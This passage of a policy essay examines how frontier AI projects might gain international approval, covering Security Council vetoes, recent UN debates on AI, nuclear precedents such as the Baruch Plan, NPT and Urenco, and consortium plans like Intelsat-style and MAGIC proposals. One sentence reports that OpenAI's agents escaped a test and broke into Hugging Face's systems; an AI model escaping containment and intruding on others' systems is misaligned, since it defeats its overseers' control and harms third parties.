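The evidence is weaker if rivals abstain. China and Russia abstained in 2011 when the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and later accused NATO of going well beyond what the resolution allowed. A rival might also vote in favour to get inspectors into the project while its intelligence service kept preparing an attack. A rival that believed the project was years from success when it voted may think differently six months later.

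Once the Council has authorized a project, the veto also protects permanent members from the consequences of breaking the agreement. If Russia sabotaged an authorized project, it could veto any sanctions, or even a resolution naming it as the attacker. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but this applies only to decisions on peaceful settlement, not to measures under Chapter VII. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. If legal status raises the cost of attacking from 15 to 18, as in the earlier example, governments acting without the Council would have to impose all of that increase on a permanent member.

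The builder has the same protection. If an American company broke a limit on automated research, the United States could veto any finding that it had done so. The Council therefore does little to solve the commitment problem. The Baruch Plan of 1946 addressed a similar difficulty by proposing that no state should be able to veto the punishment of nuclear violations.

A permanent member can also undermine a regime that it once supported. Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and for an expert panel to monitor them in 2009, but vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. If a mandate's inspectors needed a new vote every year, a veto could end their work in the same way. If the mandate had no end date, the builder could veto its withdrawal, although drafters can avoid this problem, as Resolution 2231 on Iran's nuclear programme showed. Rivals that could not revoke a mandate would be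 reluctant to let it pass.

### States without a veto

The law has more force against other capable states. India, Israel, North Korea and several American allies might be able to disable or seriously delay a foreign project, and Article 25 would bind all of them. The Council could punish an attack by any of them, unless a permanent member protected the attacker. The United States usually protects Israel, and Russia has recently protected North Korea, so states without such a patron are the most exposed to punishment.

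They would also have had less influence over the terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they must win over four elected members, and seven elected members acting together can block it. But a state outside the Council has no vote. India might have to give up building a frontier system under a resolution it had no part in adopting. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and continued its programme through years of Council sanctions, which shows how long a determined government can hold out.

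Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but does not belong to the UN, so Article 25 does not bind it. A resolution controlling the chip supply would have to cover Taiwanese factories without treating Taiwan as a state, or China would veto it.

### Whether the General Assembly could step in

All 193 UN members have a vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. A resolution on peace and security needs the support of two-thirds of the members that vote for or against it, which is 129 votes if every state takes a side. Since the "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950, the Assembly has claimed the right to recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto prevents the Council from acting.

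But these are recommendations, so the Assembly could not forbid interference with a project or ban competing ones. It could only welcome the project and urge states to leave it alone. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. An Assembly vote may still discourage sabotage by showing governments how many others object to it. However, Chapman and Reiter's results suggest that American voters would take less notice of an Assembly vote than of a Council decision.

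Approval by the Assembly would also not show that the builder's most dangerous rivals were willing to let the project proceed, which is what makes a Council mandate valuable. A project might win 150 votes even though China and Russia opposed it. The Assembly is better placed to help with the groundwork. In August 2025 it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) observes that only a few states continuously take part in the most significant international work on AI governance. The new bodies could give the other states shared evidence before anyone asked them to approve a project.

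### What the Council has done about AI

The Security Council's meetings on AI have so far dealt with the technology in general, and members disagree about whether the Council should govern AI at all. The growing number of meetings is poor evidence that the Council could agree on a mandate, because holding a meeting is a procedural matter that no state can veto.

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records calls for a responsible governance framework. China's ambassador urged states to oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says 'a certain country' is hindering the tech development of others*. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, according to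 Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The United Nations listed that meeting under the general item "Maintenance of international peace and security" because AI has no agenda item of its own. The Center on International Cooperation thinks that creating an AI agenda item, or a dedicated subsidiary body, would take more consensus among the permanent members than now exists.

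South Korea held an open debate in September 2025. By then the American government and its position had changed. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center, a research organization in Washington, contrasts this with the American approach less than a year earlier. It also reports Russia's long-standing view that work on AI in the Council would duplicate efforts elsewhere. At the end of the year Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security. According to another Stimson Center analysis, the statement avoided taking a position on governance.

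The Council came closest to the subject of frontier projects on 23 September 2026, when it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, under the French presidency. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

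The speakers mostly asked for certification. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess frontier systems and verify commitments. Bengio came closest to asking for authorization. He called for the licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Delangue argued for more open-source AI to spread capabilities and control among more companies and countries, which is hard to combine with an exclusive mandate.

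Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Anews. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* explains that, the day before, President Trump had proposed calling all artificial intelligence "superintelligence", so Kratsios was rejecting global control of AI in general. He also wanted the Council and similar bodies to focus on sharing best practices, as The Indian Express reports in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

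China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He also invited other countries to join China's initiative for global AI governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Britain and France were closer to the laboratories' position. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary said companies could not be left to protect the public, and that his French counterpart called for an international framework to regulate AI. The meeting ended without an international agreement, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

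Latvia convened a broader open debate on 24 November on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, as WAM announced in *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres said the Council had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he looked to the Assembly's panel and dialogue to build cooperation when he called for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

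At the same debate, Fu asked states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology and to protect every country's right to its peaceful use, according to Sada El-Balad's Arabic report *الصين*. Russia's ambassador said that the Charter and international law remained as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. India wanted to ensure that technological change did not deepen existing inequalities, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026), but an exclusive mandate would give legal force to one such inequality.

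These positions leave little room for a bargain. An American builder might welcome a resolution barring other states from interfering with its data centres, but China would have no reason to let it pass without inspection, limits on use or a share in the results. Kratsios rejected constraints of this kind. China supports a UN role but may not accept Council control of its own laboratories, and its objections to monopoly suggest that it would veto an exclusive mandate for an American project.

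Governments do not always keep to what they say in open debates, and the United States has already changed its position once. While it was rejecting global governance in New York, it was talking with China about a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to Arab News. The two governments can evidently deal with each other on narrow matters without the Council.

### The Council compared with a coalition

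Instead of the Council, a coalition of states that already trust one another could approve the project. A coalition could agree faster and write stricter conditions. It could also choose members with working courts and elections, which matters to anyone who fears that the project's owner will abuse its power. On the Council, two authoritarian governments could veto the safeguards against dictatorship that Forethought asks for.

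The Council's advantage is that its members include the dangerous rivals. A coalition of the United States and its allies might run an excellent inspection system and still leave China and Russia as frightened as before. They might even be more frightened, because the allies would be pooling their chips and engineers.

It is doubtful that the Council's standing with other governments would survive an exclusive mandate. Its permanent seats reflect the outcome of the Second World War. No African or Latin American country holds one, and neither does India. Many governments accept the Council's authority over wars because they see no better arrangement. They might not accept its authority to decide who may build the most valuable technology in the world, especially if the five states with vetoes shared the benefits among themselves. Other countries would give up less under a protective mandate,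 since they would remain free to build the technology themselves.

Deadlock is the more immediate objection. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have affirmed an existing treaty obligation not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. If the Council could not restate a rule that its permanent members had accepted decades earlier, it is unlikely to write a new one for AI while the United States and China are competing for the lead. A mandate seems more plausible once those two governments have reached an agreement. The Council could then extend it to other states, which the two could not do by treaty alone.

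## Nuclear programmes that won international approval

Nuclear programmes have mostly won approval outside the Security Council, through treaties, a group of supplier countries and a jointly owned company. The most ambitious scheme, which the United States proposed to the UN in 1946, never came into force. It deserves the most attention because it is the closest historical case to a leading AI builder asking frightened rivals for consent.

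### An international owner for dangerous work

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security while nations competed to develop atomic energy. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium for bombs, so an inspector has to judge what its owner intends.

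The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own and run the dangerous parts of nuclear work, including uranium mines, reactors that make plutonium, research on atomic explosives, and enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nations could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence from the Authority. In the terms used for AI, the Authority would have had an exclusive mandate for the dangerous activities.

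A country that opened its own uranium mine would have broken the rules whatever it planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have had to find the mine. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) makes the same point about the version the United States took to the UN, under which a national enrichment plant would have been a clear violation in itself. An exclusive mandate for AI could work the same way. If only one project may train systems above a certain size, inspectors who find another such training run need not ask what it is for.

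This works only if the line between safe and dangerous activities is in the right place. The consultants believed that reactor fuel could be "denatured" with an additive that made it useless for bombs but still fit for generating power. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible, although people thought it was at the time. A class of licensed power reactors would therefore have been more dangerous than the plan assumed. The consultants did expect the line to move, and they wanted the Authority to do its own research on explosives so that it would be the first to know when that happened. An AI body would need comparable expertise, and would have to hire experts away from the companies it supervised.

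The plan also proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, because the Authority could not defend them if a host country tried to seize them. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. For AI, the equivalent would be to give several members data centres and a copy of the model. That would lower the chance that one state becomes dominant, but every copy would be another target for thieves.

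The treaty that outlawed national plants would also have protected the authorized international ones from attack. The consultants thought interference with an international plant would be the clearest possible sign of danger, and they expected it to bring immediate countermeasures.

### The dispute over the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch added a demand for severe and certain penalties. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists the offences they would cover, including possession of a bomb, wilful interference with the Authority, and running a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto these penalties. Baruch argued that there was no time for a veto, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might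 have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this addition. They apparently thought that sanctions could not work in the political conditions of the time. They saw their own plan as a way to give warning. If a country seized a plant, the others would have about a year to go to war against it with conventional weapons. Wu also notes that the United States had itself supported the veto when governments negotiated the UN Charter, because it would not let anyone order American forces into action without its consent.

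American negotiators also suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" in Article 51 to include some of the steps that lead up to an atomic attack. States could then have claimed self-defence when they struck a secret bomb programme. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give states a legal basis for threatening to sabotage unauthorized projects, while authorized projects would keep the Charter's ordinary protection.

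Baruch was probably wrong to make the veto a sticking point. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it strategically worthless in this setting, because the only real sanction against a great power that built a bomb was the threat of war. A veto would have denied the other powers the Security Council's approval for a war, but it would not have stopped them from fighting one. That approval has some political value, but hardly enough to justify losing Soviet agreement, if that agreement had been available.

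### Who would give up what first

The order of the steps was a harder problem. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after an adequate control system was working. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which meant sending foreigners into the Soviet Union. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had assured Americans that they would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, because the existing plants would still be on American soil.

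Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted from the early stages and then withdrawn with little loss. They quote a complaint by Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Wu quotes a letter in which Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

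Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its only atomic advantage before anyone could check whether other states were keeping the ban.

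Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step. The same dispute is likely over AI. A builder would want its rivals to stop their sabotage now and receive their share of control when the system is finished, while the rivals would want control before giving up the ability to stop the project. The 1946 negotiators never got as far as a timetable. Wu reports that in the second year of talks they could not agree on what it meant to "destroy" a bomb, because the Soviet text did not cover the nuclear fuel inside.

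The Commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946). Gromyko had by then accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority, and Kihss, reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement left.

Soviet documents suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union were far from agreement on the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that his attention to the negotiations does not show that he wanted them to succeed. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Security Council sent the UN Atomic Energy Commission's report back to it in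 March 1947, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's work. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. Neither country had slowed its weapons programme, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Baruch Plan would have failed even if Baruch had been more flexible. Many American officials were confident of keeping their lead for years and saw little reason to bargain it away. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet plants and mines to the United States, which already had atomic bombs, and so made a preventive attack easier. Inspection of data centres might carry the same risk.

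### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up on international ownership. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let countries run dangerous facilities themselves if they promised to use them peacefully and admitted inspectors, an approach that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The UN General Assembly commended the treaty by 95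 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted the five existing nuclear weapons programmes because neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have supported a treaty that required it to disarm at once, not because the drafters approved of each programme on its merits. The cutoff date of 1 January 1967 was well chosen, since it had already passed when the two governments presented their joint draft that August, and no country could qualify by hurrying. An AI treaty that recognized existing frontier projects would need a past date for the same reason. It would also need a milestone as easy to verify as a nuclear explosion, and no AI benchmark is nearly that easy to verify.

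Recognition did not by itself protect a nuclear programme, because the NPT neither forbids attacks on recognized programmes nor requires states to help defend them. China met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, although it denounced the treaty and did not join until 1992. In August 1969, a year after the treaty opened for signature, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack, but China's legal status was surely a small part of the reason compared with its size, its few existing bombs and the American reaction.

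For all other states, whether the treaty allows a nuclear programme depends on the programme's purpose. Article IV protects the development and use of nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes" in conformity with the ban on weapons, but it does not mention enrichment. The machines that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material if they are run longer or arranged differently. In 1968 William Foster, the director of the American disarmament agency, told the Senate that enrichment under safeguards would not break the treaty. Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands later enriched uranium and remained in good standing.

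Later American governments read Article IV more narrowly. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked suppliers to refuse enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a working, full-scale plant, which would have added a second cut-off date to the first. Many countries without such plants objected that they had been promised equal treatment. Iran claimed a right to enrich under the article, while its opponents pointed to the years it had hidden its work from inspectors. The 2015 deal on Iran's programme allowed limited enrichment without settling whether Iran had that right.

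The scope of the right has stayed in dispute because fewer states would probably have signed a treaty with a precise clause, and because governments judge an enrichment plant by who owns it and whether that country has lied before, as well as by the text. A Japanese enrichment plant alarms Washington much less than an Iranian one with similar machines. An AI treaty that guaranteed a right to "peaceful" frontier development would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because a general-purpose model has military uses from the start. Rivals would still judge a project by their opinion of its builder, although authorization is supposed to give them a better basis for judgment.

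### The waiver for India

India never joined the NPT. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and it decides by consensus. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a country outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless all of its nuclear facilities were under safeguards. India could not meet this condition because it had an active weapons programme.

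In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, offered to seek an exception for it. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It also promised to adopt stricter inspection rules, to control its exports and to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement in August 2008, and the question then went to the 45 suppliers.

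Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the opposition, with support from several other small European states. They wanted the waiver to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology and to end trade automatically if India tested again. A first meeting in August ended without agreement. During the second, in early September, India's foreign minister issued a statement reaffirming the testing moratorium, and the remaining opponents dropped their objections. The waiver required the suppliers to consult if circumstances called for it, but did not include an automatic cut-off.

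Any of these states could have blocked the decision alone. But the United States lobbied them at the highest level, Russia and France also wanted to sell reactors, and each holdout that dropped out left the others more exposed to pressure. China raised doubts late in the process but did not want to be the only country blocking India. A consensus rule gives a small state a formal veto, but the state may not be able to risk using it. Minor members of an AI body may likewise fail to insist on strict conditions for a powerful applicant.

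Pakistan, the neighbour with the most to fear, was not a member of the group. It warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. It also asked the United States for a similar deal, but the United States refused. From 2009 it blocked negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, arguing that the treaty would lock in India's larger stocks. It also continued an earlier expansion of its own plutonium production. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan and claimed they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004. Other members disputed this but took no effective action.

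The 2008 Nuclear Suppliers Group waiver allowed India to buy uranium and negotiate for foreign reactors, which was its supporters' main aim. It did not reassure India's rivals. Pakistan received no waiver and expanded its own nuclear programme, while China let the decision pass and compensated Pakistan, its ally. Because Pakistan had no realistic way to stop India's programme, the case cannot show whether international approval would restrain a rival that could stop one.

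For AI, the closest equivalent to the nuclear suppliers is the small set of countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. They could approve a foreign project by agreeing to sell to it and make continued sales depend on inspection, which would give the builder a strong incentive to comply. But a vote among chip suppliers would leave out most of the states that might sabotage the project, and China would see it as little more than a more elaborate version of the export controls it already resents.

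### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to enrich uranium together. All three had been developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Centrifuges need far less electricity than the older method and are easier to hide, so a national centrifuge plant in West Germany, 25 years after the war, would have alarmed its neighbours and the Soviet Union. Urenco, the company that grew out of the treaty, still belongs in equal thirds to the British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities.

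The three governments approved the project by joining it, and the terms let them monitor one another. A joint committee with a representative from each country decides unanimously on matters such as exports and technology transfer. The treaty forbids the partners to use the project to help any non-nuclear-weapon state obtain a bomb, and inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, check the material. It also helped that the first plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and that the German plant, at Gronau, did not start until 1985.

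Joint ownership meant that West Germany could not secretly divert output from Urenco's plants without deceiving the two partners who helped run them. West Germany still had access to the technology, since German engineers had designed some of the machines. The arrangement worked because the partners already trusted one another a good deal. They were NATO allies, and West Germany had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954. The Soviet Union had pressed for the NPT largely to keep the bomb away from the Germans, yet it made no move against the plants. The NPT and the American presence in Germany probably reassured it more than Urenco did. Urenco also had no exclusive mandate, and France stayed out and led its own consortium, Eurodif.

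Three governments set up Urenco partly to contain centrifuge technology, but it became the main source of that technology's spread. Although the partners had guarded against one another, the technology leaked from an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. A. Q. Khan joined the laboratory in 1972, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers, which Pakistan used to enrich uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

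Urenco learned from this, and when it later shared its centrifuges with France, the partners used a "black box" arrangement, in which the customer runs the machines but does not receive the knowledge needed to copy them. A joint AI project could similarly let members use a system without holding its weights. This would protect the weights better than giving each member a copy, but members would depend on whoever held the weights, so the plan would protect less well against one state's dominance.

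### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and nuclear technology, including that private companies build most AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. Three other differences matter more for authorizing AI projects.

The IAEA can count nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb and looks for losses on that scale. Theft reduces the owner's stock of plutonium, but a developer whose model weights are copied still has them all and may not notice. Chips are the best thing to count instead because they are physical, expensive and made in few places. However, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall each year in the same way.

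Nuclear programmes also moved slowly enough for diplomacy. The consultants of 1946 expected the American monopoly to fade over five to twenty years. The Soviet test came sooner, but still left more than three years for talks. India's waiver took three years from the first announcement. At the tenfold speed-up mentioned earlier, thirty years of progress would occur during a negotiation of that length, and the project that members finally approved would be very different from the one in the application. Governments would also have less time to respond to a breach. Baruch worried that a country might need only twelve months to make a bomb using a stolen plant, but a government that seized a finished AI system could start using it the same day.

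Finally, most of the rivals that tolerated an approved nuclear programme already had nuclear weapons. China and Pakistan had them when India received its waiver, and the American and Soviet arsenals were secure by the time of the NPT. Their L in the earlier model was low because one more reactor or bomb on the other side would not end their independence. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating, and that the value of AI has no obvious plateau. A rival of an AI project would be closer to Stalin's position in 1946, when another country had a technology that the Soviet Union lacked and he preferred to build his own.

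## A joint consortium that builds the system itself

A government in Stalin's position might drop its own project if it could have a share in the other country's. Under a consortium, several states would jointly own one frontier AI project. If a potential saboteur were one of the owners, an attack would destroy some of its own property, which would raise C in the earlier model. Having a say over the finished system would also lower L.

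These effects apply only to members. Most plans for an AI consortium begin with allies, as Urenco did, and so would leave out the most dangerous rivals.

### Intelsat

The closest commercial precedent is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first global network of communications satellites. Philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

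President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, but the Americans led in communications satellites, and Kennedy wanted a quick success. He could have left the work to AT&T, the telephone company, but its planned network would have served mainly rich countries. Congress instead created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to build the system with other nations. American officials kept the talks away from the UN because they feared the Soviet Union would stall them, and because they wanted weighted votes instead of one vote per country.

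In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements creating Intelsat. Votes depended on expected use of the satellite system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning some European votes. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites, and members received a return on their investment and free access to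 the technical data. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because the interim agreements required a renegotiation, and everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

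The definitive agreements also relaxed the limits on competitors. The interim agreements had ruled out separate regional systems, and from 1965 a presidential directive banned launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. The ban was effective because Europe had no suitable rocket of its own until Ariane in 1979. The definitive agreements kept the language of a single global system but gave members a procedure for setting up separate ones. Regional systems were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s, and President Reagan let American companies join them in 1984. Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, and its members privatized it in 2001.

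The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. It proposed its own system, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971, but Intersputnik remained tiny by comparison. Most long-distance Soviet communications were domestic, so the country had little need for an international network.

Intelsat shows that a leading state may choose to share an important technology it could have built alone, and that allies will accept a minority position in return for access and some influence. The founders reached agreement in only two years. But the case provides very little evidence about exemption from deterrent threats, because the Soviet Union had no reason to attack a network that relayed telephone calls and television and could not end Soviet independence. Even with so little at stake, the Soviet Union built a rival system after being excluded. The armed forces of member states also kept their own satellites,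 so Intelsat never had to share the most sensitive equipment.

The Americans gave up little by conceding future votes, because they expected their lead to shrink anyway. A state that expects its AI lead to grow would be giving up much more, and Forethought accepts that the United States may then be less willing to make the trade. Its partners would also have less reason to rely on a promised renegotiation, since they would be weaker when it came.

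### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) turns this history into a plan and includes a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the note a work in progress, does not currently plan to continue this line of research, and is sure that many of the details are wrong. It is still useful because few other proposals are specific enough to test.

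The consortium would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries could buy shares and join as ordinary members. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could do the same, but without votes. The treaty invites China to join but does not make it a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership more likely.

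The United States would hold just over half of the votes and host half the computing power, and other founders would host the rest on their territory. The consortium would hire one or more existing laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The project aims to get far enough ahead of everyone else that it can slow down or pause when the work becomes dangerous. Shared kill switches and divided model weights would make it harder for the United States to seize the finished system.

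Members would need the consortium's approval to train other models above 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). They would also have to let inspectors verify that these models were not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The consortium would run its own project and license others. This is awkward because a competitor would be judging whether an applicant's work was too dangerous to continue.

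Like Intelsat's founders, the members would begin with interim terms, and they would have to agree on definitive ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the leader's advantage was shrinking. This consortium might renegotiate just after the largest shift in power in history, and Powell's argument implies that states that were weak by then could not count on generous terms.

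MacAskill gives several reasons why the United States might join anyway. It would share the cost, gain access to foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also press it to join. The chipmaking states could withhold equipment or sell it to China instead, and a group of democracies could start a competing project. Some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States went ahead alone. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is close. He adds that the threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under the plan.

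Threats of sabotage would thus help to create the consortium, and they would be dropped in exchange for membership. But the founders' threats would be mostly economic. The Netherlands can refuse to sell lithography machines, but nobody expects it to attack a US data centre. China and Russia are the states most likely to use force, and the founders' bargain with the United States would not bind them.

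### MAGIC and plans modelled on CERN

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be more likely to include the rivals. The United States and China could champion it together, with an early and credible promise that every other country could join. MAGIC would have an exclusive mandate, so its members would ban all other advanced AI development. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the idea and describes MAGIC as the world's only AGI project, protected by a global cap on computing power.

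Governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold and about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. The limit would fall as algorithms improved. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

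MAGIC would first try to match the capabilities of existing models using designs that its researchers could prove safe. It would build more capable models only if that succeeded. The work would take place in one isolated facility, possibly in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

A rival inside MAGIC would have less to fear than one outside MacAskill's consortium, because no country would be racing ahead and the rival would share in the results. But Hausenloy and colleagues expect security to limit who can work on the most advanced systems, and they suggest that many countries join the ban while few take part in the research. If the facility excluded Chinese scientists as a security risk, China would have closed its own laboratories in return for a project it could not properly observe. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, but they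 suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans, which would again leave China out at the start.

Other plans are modeled on CERN. European states founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them, and advanced AI also needs very expensive equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) thinks the comparison fails on security. Rivals can share an accelerator because its results have few military uses, whereas frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset and would attract spies. He concludes that a joint American-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable.

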